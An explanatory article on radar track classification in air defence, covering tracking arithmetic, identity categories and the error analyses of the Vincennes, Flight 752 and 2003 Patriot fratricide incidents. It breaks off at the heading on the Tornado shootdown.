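# Track classification errors in automated military sensors and their consequences for targeting decisions

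## What a track is and how it gets its label

Military radars and other sensors detect objects far beyond visual range. Their computers follow each object as a track, a running estimate of its position and motion built from repeated detections. A computer or crew member then gives the track a label consisting of the object's type (such as fighter, ballistic missile, drone or bird) and its identity (friend, neutral, hostile or unknown). The crews of missile batteries, warships and fighter aircraft rely on these labels when deciding whether to fire. A wrong label can lead to a false engagement, in which a weapon or its crew fires at an object that should have been left alone, or to a missed threat, a hostile object that nobody fires at.

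The inventors of early radar saw immediately that it could detect aircraft at night and through cloud but would not show whose aircraft they were, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993). Fratricide is the military term for firing on one's own side.

### From echo to engagement

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after a time t comes from a range of ct/2. An echo that takes 400 microseconds comes from 60 km away. The direction of the beam gives the bearing. Noise in the receiver also produces small peaks, so the radar's software discards everything below a set strength and reports the rest as detections, each with a range, a bearing and a time. Lowering that threshold lets the radar detect weaker echoes from small or distant objects, but it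 also lets more noise through as false detections.

The next step joins detections into tracks. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for air defence, defines a track as "a digital representation of an object" and requires a machine process or a human operator to evaluate the detections first. Tracking software continuously decides which new detections belong to which existing tracks, a task called association, and corrects each track's position and speed accordingly. It opens new tracks for the detections left over and drops tracks that have gone too long without a new detection.

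Suppose a radar detects an object at 60 km and, four seconds later, at 59 km. The software computes a closing speed of 250 metres per second. If each range measurement is uncertain by 50 metres, the speed from that one pair is uncertain by about 18 metres per second (50 × √2 ÷ 4), so the software keeps averaging over later detections. The result is a numbered track with a position, a speed and a heading.

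The computer or an operator estimates the type from these figures and from finer features of the echo. The type indicates what the object can do next. For example, an aircraft can turn, while a ballistic missile whose motor has burned out falls along a predictable arc. The computer or operator judges identity from different evidence, such as coded radio replies, agreed flight routes and the place where the track began.

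Threat ranking then orders the labelled tracks by urgency. A simple measure of urgency is the time to arrival, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. An aircraft 60 km away closing at 250 metres per second arrives in 240 seconds, while a drone 15 km away closing at 50 metres per second takes 300 seconds, so the aircraft ranks first even though it is farther away. A track labelled as a friend drops out of the ranking.

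Engagement is the last step. In Patriot, the US Army's long-range surface-to-air missile system, a computer in the control station sends a launch command to a selected launcher once a target has been identified as hostile. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army manual, the radar then picks up the outgoing missile, the computer steers it close to the target, and the missile's own seeker takes over for the final approach.

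Patriot can fire in two modes, according to a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS by John Hawley, a psychologist who first dealt with the system in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends firing and a person must approve it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system to illustrate how armed services differ in their use of such equipment.

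US doctrine, as set out by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguishes the authority to assign a track an identity, the authority to prepare an engagement (by sending a fighter towards the track, for instance) and the authority to fire. Who holds the authority to fire can depend on the track's type. In the Joint Chiefs' example, the decision to fire at an aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher, while an individual missile unit may decide for itself whether to fire at a ballistic missile. An error in type can therefore change who makes the decision and how many people look at the track beforehand.

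In real systems, these steps repeat. The radar keeps updating the track, and the crew can revise the label for as long as the track lasts.

### Type and identity

The Office of Technology Assessment gives good reasons to treat an aircraft's type and its side as separate parts of the label, even though in some wars a given type belongs to only one side. One way of recognising an aircraft by radar uses the slight frequency shifts that the spinning blades of a jet engine add to the echo. This method can tell a fighter from a transport, but it recognises only the engine, and the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport use the same one. Even a perfect reading of the type may not show which side the aircraft belongs to, since allies and enemies flew some of the same equipment in the 1991 Gulf War.

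An aircraft's identity can also be clear when its type is unknown. If an airborne surveillance radar follows an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy runway, few people would dispute that it is an enemy aircraft. But that identification is tied to the track. If the radar loses the aircraft behind a mountain, the next detection starts a new track, and nothing in the new echo links it to the enemy airfield.

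For a few types of object, deciding what a track is also decides whether it is labeled hostile. If only the enemy is launching ballistic missiles in an area, labeling a track a ballistic missile also labels it hostile.

NATO forces use a common set of identity categories. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) takes its definitions from a NATO agreement and assigns each category a display colour. The shape of the frame around a symbol also shows the identity, and the icon inside the frame shows what the object is. The definitions below paraphrase the 2014 edition; the current edition is *Joint Military Symbology* (2022).

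| Category | Meaning | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification | Yellow |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend | Cyan |
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
| Neutral | It appears neither to support nor to oppose friendly forces | Green |
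| Suspect | It is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality | Red |
| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces | Red |

Pending is strictly a status, not an identity. The difference between pending and unknown matters in practice because a pending track has not yet been checked and may turn out to be a friend, while an unknown track has been checked without being identified. Suspect and hostile share a colour, so an operator has to look at the frame to tell them apart.

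A track can meet the definition of hostile by its behaviour alone, without proof of nationality, so an airliner that appears to be diving at a warship could qualify. As a safeguard, the definition states that the designation "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage". Rules of engagement, the orders that state when a weapon may be fired and by whom, govern clearance separately.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is one of two technologies that supply much of the evidence for a track's identity. An interrogator sends a coded radio signal, and a working friendly transponder replies. The signal is sent in the same direction as the radar beam so that the crew can match the reply to a track. A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but getting no reply proves little, since a friendly transponder may be broken, jammed or switched off.

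A data link is a radio network on which units share tracks and report their own positions. Link 16 is the most widespread in Western forces, and over 60 countries have adopted or are adopting it, according to MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024). A battery can use a label that another unit established with better sensors, but it can also inherit that unit's mistake. Units' equipment also varies, and not everyone on the network receives the same identity information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore advise planners to consider using fewer categories, to reduce confusion and the risk of friendly fire.

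The US Joint Chiefs define combat identification as achieving a characterisation of an object accurate enough "to support an engagement decision". The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records that the definition said "attaining" rather than "achieving" until the doctrine was reissued in April 2023. How much accuracy is enough depends on what the commander stands to lose by waiting.

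### The possible errors

A label can be wrong about identity, about type, or about whether there is an object at all.

| True object | Assigned label | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral aircraft | Hostile | A false engagement |
| Hostile aircraft or missile | Friend or neutral | A missed threat, and damage to whatever the crew was defending |
| Object of one type, such as an aircraft | Another type, such as a missile | A false engagement under rules meant for the other type; for a real threat, the wrong weapon or none |
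| No object | Any type and identity | Wasted missiles and attention; a false engagement if a real aircraft is close to the false track |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn of the first two errors when discussing systems that assign identities automatically, such as Patriot and Aegis. Automatic identification reduces the crew's work and speeds it up when the sky is crowded, but it can also lead to fire at friendly forces or civilians and to "inadvertent protection for the enemy". A false engagement leaves wreckage and usually prompts an inquiry, whereas a crew that wrongly dismisses a hostile track may never learn of the mistake unless the object hits something.

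Errors of type have killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar emissions) and the other as a tactical ballistic missile.

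Patriot's task in that campaign was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, so if the system had classified the two aircraft correctly by type, they would not have been targets, whatever their identity. The Board also found that the coalition's IFF had performed very poorly, so the identity half of the label offered little protection once the type was wrong.

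A track with no object behind it can come from noise, stray reflections or another unit's misplaced data. Firing at such a track puts any aircraft near the predicted intercept point at risk, because a missile such as Patriot's flies to that point and then searches for a target with its own seeker.

### How 240 seconds go

The crew would discover most of these errors if it had unlimited time. An invented example shows how little time it has. An unlabelled track is 60 km from a missile battery and heading straight for it at 250 metres per second, so it will arrive in 60,000 ÷ 250 = 240 seconds. That speed, 900 km/h, is normal for both an airliner and a fighter, so it does not identify the type of aircraft. The battery's interceptor missile averages 1,000 metres per second. The durations below are illustrative.

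| Step | Seconds used | Time elapsed (seconds) | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software averages five more detections, one every four seconds | 20 | 20 | 55 km |
| The computer and an operator estimate the type | 20 | 40 | 50 km |
| The crew sends an IFF question and repeats it | 10 | 50 | 47.5 km |
| An operator checks flight plans and the data link, then calls the aircraft by radio | 40 | 90 | 37.5 km |
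| The crew ranks the track and asks a higher command for permission to fire | 30 | 120 | 30 km |
| The commander approves and the crew launches | 15 | 135 | 26.3 km |
| The interceptor reaches the object | 21 | 156 | 21 km |
| The crew judges whether it hit | 15 | 171 | 17.3 km |
| If it missed, a second interceptor reaches the object | 14 | 185 | 13.8 km |

The interceptor and object close at 1,250 metres per second, so the two flight times are 21 seconds for 26.25 km and about 14 seconds for 17.25 km. If the second interceptor also misses, 55 seconds remain. On this schedule the crew can ask every question once, but has no spare time if a radio call goes unanswered or a colleague disagrees about the type.

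The margin disappears if the object is an aircraft carrying a missile it can release from 30 km away. The crew must intercept the aircraft at that distance or farther out. The aircraft gets there after 120 seconds and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to cover 30 km, so the crew must launch by 90 seconds, just as the identity checks end. This leaves no time for ranking, permission and approval, which take 45 seconds. Either the crew drops some of the earlier checks, or someone has delegated the decision to the battery in advance.

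A ballistic missile closing at 1,000 metres per second would cover the same 60 km in one minute, less time than the labelling steps alone take in the table. Crews need a shorter procedure for such targets, with no radio call or request to a distant headquarters. If the computer wrongly labels an aircraft as a missile at the 40-second mark, a crew that follows the missile procedure will skip the checks that could have exposed the mistake.

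## Aligning the sensors and keeping tracks apart

A crew working through such a schedule assumes that the track follows a single real object and shows it in the right place. If the software attaches a friendly aircraft's track to another aircraft, or draws an airliner on the wrong side of the map, a computer or operator can read the evidence on the screen correctly and still label the wrong aircraft. Faults like these contributed to the loss of two airliners, Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

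### Following one object

After the radar detects an object at 60 km and, four seconds later, at 59 km, the software predicts where the object will be before the next detection arrives. If the object keeps a steady speed, it will cover the same distance again, so the predicted range is 59 + (59 − 60) = 58 km.

The prediction contains the errors of both measurements. If each error has a standard deviation of 50 metres, the prediction's error has a standard deviation of 50 × √5, or about 112 metres, because the later measurement counts twice. The next detection's error also has a standard deviation of 50 metres, so the distance between prediction and detection should have a standard deviation of √(112² + 50²), or about 122 metres.

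The software uses this figure to set a gate, which is a region around the predicted position. When it updates the track, it ignores any detection outside the gate. A gate of three standard deviations, here 367 metres either way, should contain the object's echo 99.7% of the time if the object holds its speed. Designers make the gate wider for aircraft that may turn or accelerate, and they set similar limits for bearing and height.

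Suppose the next detection comes from 58.06 km, which is 60 metres from the prediction. The software moves the track 0.83 of the way towards the detection, to 58.05 km. This fraction is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the measurement, here 5 ÷ (5 + 1). As detections accumulate, the predictions improve and the fraction falls, so a single stray detection has less effect.

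Association becomes harder when several aircraft fly close together. Suppose the software predicts aircraft A at 300 metres and aircraft B at 750 metres along a line, and the radar reports detections at 0 and 500 metres. The detection at 500 metres is the closer one to A, but assigning it to A leaves B with the detection at 0, giving errors of 200 and 750 metres. Assigning the detection at 0 to A and the one at 500 to B gives errors of 300 and 250 metres. Good tracking software therefore compares whole sets of pairings, often by adding up the squared errors, which total 602,500 for the first set and 152,500 for the second.

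Even the best pairing can be wrong if two aircraft cross closer together than the radar can distinguish. Their tracks may then swap. The software follows both aircraft without a break, but the friend label ends up on the wrong one, and the screen looks the same as it would without a swap.

A track can also split. If an aircraft turns so sharply that its next detection falls outside the gate, the software may open a second track for it, and the new track starts without a label. The old track is now stale, but the software carries it forward along its last known course for a while in case the aircraft reappears. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second that starts turning at three degrees per second will be about 2.5 km from its carried-forward position after 20 seconds. While the stale track lasts, the screen shows a labelled track with no aircraft under it and an unlabelled track for the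 real aircraft. Software usually widens the gate of a stale track to improve the chance of finding the aircraft again, but a wider gate also makes it more likely that a different aircraft will fall inside and be given the label.

### Merging tracks from several sensors

Each radar measures range and bearing from its own position, so a network has to convert the measurements to a common map before it can merge them. For a radar at map position (E, N), an object at range R and bearing θ, measured clockwise from north, lies at

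east = E + R sin θ, north = N + R cos θ.

An object's calculated position depends on the radar's own position and on the direction its equipment treats as north. Correcting errors in these two values is called alignment. If the radar's recorded position is wrong by 200 metres, every object's plotted position shifts by the same 200 metres. An error in orientation is worse at long range because it rotates the whole picture around the radar. A bearing error of δ displaces an object at range R by 2R sin(δ/2), so a one-degree error at 100 km is a displacement of about 1.75 km.

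Suppose two radars follow the same friendly aircraft. Radar A is correctly aligned, and its interrogator has received a valid IFF reply. Radar B is 100 km from the aircraft, has no interrogator and is misaligned by one degree. The merging software treats two tracks as the same object if they lie within 1 km of each other. These tracks are 1.75 km apart, so it keeps both.

The crew now sees two fighters flying side by side, one labelled friend and the other unknown. Even if a classifier assigned the right type to both tracks, the display would still show one aircraft too many. If the crew decides the unknown fighter is an enemy and fires, the only aircraft near the aim point is the friendly one.

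At ranges below 57 km, a one-degree error displaces an object by less than 1 km, so the software merges the tracks and the duplicate disappears. A crew that tests its alignment on a nearby aircraft may therefore find nothing wrong. Widening the gate to 2 km would remove the duplicate at 100 km as well, but it would also merge two real aircraft flying 1.5 km apart, and an enemy following a friendly aircraft could be absorbed into the friendly track. Tracks can also merge cleanly when the alignment is wrong, because two radars that take north from the same faulty reference will agree on the wrong position. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the alignment is right.

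### Flight 752

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops. It was retaliating for an American drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected a counterstrike and positioned mobile missile units around Tehran, but it left the airspace over the city open, according to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). One of these units, a Russian-made SA-15 vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles, had arrived at Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, around midnight.

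Iran's investigators traced the disaster to this launcher's alignment. In their interim report, in July 2020, they put the error at 107 degrees and blamed a failure to follow the alignment procedure, according to an Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post. In the final report, in March 2021, they put it at 105 degrees. They linked the error to a move of about 100 metres that the crew made at 04:54 on the morning of the disaster, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*.

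The international airport lay southeast of the launcher, at a bearing of roughly 135 degrees. Adding the 105-degree error gives 240 degrees, roughly southwest and towards Iraq. The error also rotated the direction of flight, so an airliner climbing away to the northwest would have appeared to be heading east-northeast, towards Tehran. At a range of 12 km, the formula that gave 1.75 km for the one-degree error gives a displacement of 19 km. The missile could still hit the airliner because the same radar tracked the airliner and steered the missile, so the error shifted both positions equally.

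Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off at 06:12. At 06:13:56 the launcher's operator began to assess it and classified it as a threat, apparently as a cruise missile. By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre at 06:14:19, but the message did not get through. Procedure required the centre's permission to fire, but the operator fired without it at 06:14:39, and the missile exploded near the aircraft 17 seconds later. The operator fired a second missile at 06:15:09. The airliner crashed at 06:18:23, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit it.

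A false bearing does not fully explain the mistake, because it leaves an object's measured range, speed and height unchanged. The radar could still have shown a large aircraft climbing, unlike an approaching cruise missile. Experts consulted by the Government of Canada made this point, although they did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude. They also suggested that the operator may have fixated on a sector that seemed to face Iraq and paid too little attention to the other evidence.

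A Canadian team of officials with access to classified intelligence accepted much of Iran's account. They considered it likely that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and they found no evidence of a planned attack and nothing to contradict the claim that he had fired without permission. But they disputed Iran's explanation of how such a large error arose and why nobody noticed it.

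The team doubted that the 100-metre move had caused the misalignment. The launcher would probably have driven that distance under its own power, and such systems do not normally need realigning afterwards. Crews usually power down an SA-15 before carrying it on a trailer, and it can then lose its orientation. If that happened here, the error could date from the launcher's arrival at midnight, but the team could not confirm this.

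Iran also said that the launcher had been on standby, probably with its radar off, until 06:07. FlightGlobal pointed out that four other flights had left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39, after the launcher had moved. If the radar was off, the crew could not have seen that these flights appeared to come from the wrong direction. The Government of Canada found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would have sat inactive for over an hour. If the launcher had been operating since midnight, nine departing airliners would have given the crew and its commanders a chance to notice the fault, because directions from the command network would not have matched those on the launcher's screen. Canada had no access to the launcher's recorders, so it based its argument on how such units normally operate. Iran has not released records that would settle this.

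The Canadian team also could not confirm that the operator had made the failed call, and it found no evidence of jamming or a cyberattack. The network may have been overloaded, but that should have affected other launchers too. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but Iran's own timeline has 43 seconds between the start of the assessment and the first launch.

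Canada's broadest objection was that Iran's civil investigators had treated the conduct of the armed forces as outside their remit. They did not explain how the operator had been trained or what he did to verify the target. They also did not explain why he had not been told about the flight, although by their own account a military centre had approved its departure about 17 minutes before take-off. Iran International reported that Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called the final report a "cynical attempt to hide the true reasons" for the shootdown.

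### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system of radar, computers and missiles. Its radar tracked the airliner accurately from just after take-off. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

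The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew had associated another aircraft's IFF reply with the airliner. Only military aircraft use transponder mode 2, while civil and military aircraft both use mode 3. The airliner sent an ordinary mode 3 code throughout the flight. But the ship's identification supervisor briefly saw a mode 2 code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

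The supervisor's IFF display had its own range gate, which accepted replies only from a chosen area and did not move with the selected track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the gate stayed over the airport. The inquiry concluded that the mode 2 reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computer, which matched replies to tracks by position, never attached a mode 2 reply to the airliner.

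The crew had other chances to correct the label. Cox (2018) recounts in *The Fog of War* that the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight. The flight was 27 minutes late, the room was dark, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. An officer then called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement.

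The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry found from the ship's tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the readout in front of him. The large screens that the senior officers watched could not display altitude.

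Fogarty could not fully explain these reports. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the figures to fit an attack. The petty officer may instead have called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused range with altitude on the readout. Fogarty also concluded that 7,800 feet, an altitude one crew member remembered, was the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

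Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Automation bias means relying on a machine's recommendation more than its reliability warrants. The crew made the reverse mistake and believed a colleague over correct data. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings.

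**The changed track number**

The inquiry's timeline shows that the Vincennes first reported the airliner on the data link as track 4474 and later as track 4131. Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred because no other object on the link had carried the number 4131, but he did not discuss what happened to the number 4474.

That number is central to the explanation Rogers gave later. Dotterway (1992) interviewed him and set out the explanation in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Each ship had a block of track numbers, and the Vincennes had 4400 to 4576. The frigate USS Sides detected the same airliner and gave it a number from the wrong block, then dropped off the link and came back with another number, 4131. The computer on the Vincennes correctly identified 4474 and 4131 as the same aircraft. It kept 4131 and released 4474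 without alerting anyone.

A third ship, USS Spruance, then used 4474 for an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 nautical miles (185 km) away. A British warship relayed that track into the network the Vincennes was using. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The console returned the A-6's figures, so Rogers was told that 4474 was descending.

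The inquiry's own timeline strongly supports part of this account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected track 4474, which was plainly not the airliner.

| | Airliner, track 4131 | Other aircraft, track 4474 | Crew members' later recollections of the airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the ship | 20 nautical miles, closing to 10 at launch | 110 nautical miles | About 15 nautical miles or less |
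| Speed | 360 to 385 knots | 448 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| Altitude | 10,000 feet, climbing to about 13,000 at launch | 11,900 feet | About 7,800 feet |

The speeds are the most informative figures. A crew under stress might well have misread a climb as a descent, but the airliner never exceeded 385 knots on the tapes, and two crew members remembered speeds close to that of the other aircraft. Dotterway compared the recorded and remembered figures statistically and concluded that they supported the presence of a second aircraft.

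The account also calls for caution. It comes from the officer who gave the order to fire, and nobody has identified the person who typed the number. Investigators could not recover what the consoles of Rogers and his closest advisers had displayed. The timing is also a problem, because track 4474 left the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, apparently just before Rogers received the false reports, which the inquiry dated to the final half-minute. Another crew member remembered seeing a descent earlier, when the airliner was 20 to 25 nautical miles away and the other aircraft was probably still in the system. The mix-up could therefore have started the belief that the airliner was descending, but it does not easily explain the reports that followed.

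Later writers differ in how firmly they state the case. *The Vicennes incident*, another Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the exchange of numbers as one possible explanation. Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, presents it as fact, but says that the computer, rather than the Spruance, reused 4474.

The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, followed the same aircraft and judged it to be an airliner. According to a case study from the U.S. Naval Institute, he saw that track 4131 was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The two ships had shared a track number over the data link but had not exchanged their assessments of the track. Cox writes that Carlson did not pass on his because he assumed the Vincennes had the better picture.

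### Checks that catch these faults

The simplest check on alignment is to compare the radar's measurements with aircraft whose positions are known. Many airliners broadcast their satellite-derived positions, and friendly military aircraft can report theirs over a data link. For each aircraft, the crew or the software subtracts the true bearing from the measured one. If every difference is close to 105 degrees, the radar is misaligned. At Bidkaneh, checking against a single airliner would have been enough to alert the crew.

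Detecting smaller errors takes several measurements. If a radar's random bearing error is 0.3 degrees, the average of nine independent comparisons is uncertain by 0.3 ÷ √9 = 0.1 degrees, so a constant error of one degree stands out clearly. Aircraft in different directions help identify the cause, because an error in the radar's orientation adds the same angle everywhere, while an error in its position produces angular errors that change with direction and distance. Since jamming or deception can corrupt broadcast positions, a fixed landmark such as a radio mast is a useful second reference.

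The comparison has to be made after every move and restart, before the crew has authority to fire. A launcher that goes from standby to operation five minutes before an airliner takes off may have had no traffic to use for the comparison. In that case, its crew should treat every bearing as unconfirmed until one has been verified by another unit or against a landmark.

Software can detect possible duplicate tracks by checking for pairs that keep the same speed, heading and separation. Aircraft flying in formation also match this description, so the software needs to compare several pairs. If the gaps are 1.05 km at a range of 60 km, 1.75 km at 100 km and 2.62 km at 150 km, and all lie in the same rotational direction around one radar, a one-degree misalignment explains them. Real formations are very unlikely to produce that pattern. To handle swapped labels, the software can mark both labels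 as doubtful whenever two tracks pass too close to separate, and the crew can repeat the IFF question once the aircraft have moved apart.

The right rule on track numbers depends partly on which account of the Vincennes incident is correct. If the ship's computer reassigned 4474, a ten-minute hold on released numbers would have kept it out of use for longer than the airliner's flight. If the Spruance assigned it, a hold on the Vincennes would not have helped. The network would have needed to reject numbers from outside a ship's block and to stop two groups of ships from using the same block when their tracks could meet. In either case, the computer should have alerted everyone following the airliner when its number changed.

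Fogarty's recommendations to the U.S. Department of Defense addressed the IFF reading and the altitude reports. He asked the Navy to look for a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track and to reconsider the large screens so that they could show altitude. Crowe suggested the screens should also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. When the Pentagon released the findings, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

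Crews can also protect themselves by giving a position with every track number. Shortly before the launch, the airliner was 16 nautical miles from the Vincennes on a bearing of 18 degrees. About a minute earlier, the other aircraft had been 110 nautical miles away on a bearing of 139 degrees. If Rogers had asked about "4474, bearing 018, 16 miles", an operator who typed in the number would have had immediate reason to doubt the answer.

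## Assigning a type by rules on speed, path and radar signature

Even when a track follows a single object and shows it in the right place, the computer or an operator still has to identify the object. The simplest method is a written rule under which the computer assigns a type if the track's speed, path and echo all fall within set limits. In March 2003 a rule of this kind led an American Patriot battery to shoot down a British Tornado that was on its way to land, because the Tornado met the limits for an anti-radiation missile.

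### What a radar can measure

The figures below are rough, and some models in every group fall outside them. Radar cross-section is the strength of an object's echo, expressed as an area.

| Type | Speed (metres per second) | Usual path | Radar cross-section (square metres) | Moving parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 70–260 | Gentle climb and descent, cruise at 9–12 km | 10–100 | Engine fans |
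| Fighter | 70–600 | Any, including steep dives | 1–10 | Engine fans |
| Cruise missile | 200–300 | Low and level | 0.1–1 | Small jet engine |
| Anti-radiation missile | 200–1,000 | Descent towards a radar | 0.05–0.5 | Usually none |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 1,000–2,000 | Falling arc | 0.1–1 | None |
| Small drone | 0–50 | Low, sometimes hovering | 0.01–0.1 | Rotors or propeller |
| Bird | 5–25 | Mostly below 2 km | 0.001–0.05 | Wings |
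| Balloon | Same as the wind | Drift at any height | 0.001–1 | None |

Speed easily distinguishes a ballistic missile from a bird, but it is much less useful around 250 metres per second, where airliners, fighters, cruise missiles and slowing anti-radiation missiles all fly.

Altitude rules out some types, since few birds fly at 10 km, but a missile or aircraft passes through every lower height as it descends. Altitude also affects how soon the radar can detect an object, because the curve of the Earth hides low flyers. The longest line of sight, in kilometres, is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. An antenna 4 metres up can detect a cruise missile flying at 30 metres only within about 31 km. At 250 metres per second, the missile would reach the antenna about two minutes later.

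The sine of the angle of a climb or dive is the vertical speed divided by the total speed. Airliners usually descend at about 3 degrees. A military aircraft flying at 220 metres per second and losing 20 metres of height each second descends at 5.2 degrees. Many missiles dive more steeply, but one launched from far away or from a low point may approach at an angle as shallow as an aircraft's.

A ballistic missile's path is distinctive because, once the motor has burned out and while the missile is above most of the atmosphere, only gravity changes its course. In ten seconds it falls ½ × 9.8 × 10² = 490 metres below the straight line it was following, while an aircraft on a steady course stays on the line. A radar with an error of 50 metres can tell the two apart. The test is weaker on short or noisy tracks and late in the fall, when air resistance slows the missile. In 2003, the Patriot system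 mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

Radar cross-section overlaps heavily between types. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of the range, so the software must correct for distance before comparing objects. Even then, a fighter's cross-section can change a hundredfold as it turns, and a fighter flying straight at the radar can look as small as a missile. Cross-section also depends on material as well as size. A metal-coated sphere 45 cm across has a cross-section of about π × 0.225² = 0.16 square metres, which is larger than that of many small drones.

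Other features come from the frequency of the echo. An object closing at speed v raises this frequency by 2v/λ, called the Doppler shift, where λ is the radar's wavelength. With a wavelength of 3 cm, an aircraft closing at 250 metres per second produces a shift of about 16,700 hertz (cycles per second).

The blades of a jet engine add smaller shifts around that value. If an engine has 30 fan blades and turns 80 times a second, the extra lines lie 2,400 hertz apart. These lines are strong evidence against a rocket-powered missile, which has no fan. Their absence is much weaker evidence for one, because the radar can detect them only if it has a view into the front or back of the engine for long enough. The lines also identify only the engine, not the aircraft, as in the example of the Boeing 757 and the C-17.

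Spinning rotors and beating wings both spread a radar echo slightly in frequency. A drone's rotor blade 12 cm long, turning 100 times a second, has a tip speed of 75 metres per second and spreads the echo by up to 5,000 hertz on either side. A bird's wingtip moving at 3 metres per second spreads it by only 200 hertz, in a slow rhythm. A balloon has no moving parts and produces neither pattern. But a plastic blade returns a much weaker echo than the drone's body, so at long range noise can hide the blade's echo and make the drone look like a balloon.

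A range profile shows how an object's echo spreads out along the radar's line of sight. The radar can separate points as close as c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the pulse. With a range of 150 megahertz, it can separate points 1 metre apart. A 40-metre airliner flying towards the radar then covers about 40 of these 1-metre steps, while a 4-metre missile covers four. The profile separates large objects from small ones well, but different fighters are harder to tell apart because they are similar in length. It also changes when the aircraft turns by a few degrees, so a stored example may no longer match.

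### Rules as envelopes

A rule sets minimum and maximum values for several of these measurements. These limits define the rule's envelope, and the computer assigns the type only if every measurement falls inside it.

Suppose a battery classifies an object as an anti-radiation missile if it is heading for the battery's radar and its speed and dive angle are within set limits. Over several months, 10,000 aircraft descend towards the battery. Its designers test the rule on 100 simulated attacks by missiles from many countries. All the numbers are invented.

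| Envelope | Speed (metres per second) | Dive angle | Missiles caught, out of 100 | Aircraft caught, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 450–1,000 | 15–60° | 60 | 0 |
| Medium | 300–1,000 | 8–60° | 90 | 30 |
| Wide | 200–1,000 | 4–60° | 100 | 1,000 |

Widening the envelope from narrow to medium catches 30 more missiles and 30 more aircraft. Widening it from medium to wide catches only ten more missiles but another 970 aircraft, including the one descending at 5.2 degrees. The number of aircraft rises so sharply because the slowest missiles fly in the part of the envelope where ordinary military traffic is densest.

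The designers could also require that the object has not answered an IFF interrogation. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, the wide envelope catches 20 friendly aircraft instead of 1,000. Those 20 have faulty transponders, so the crew has lost its best means of recognising them.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

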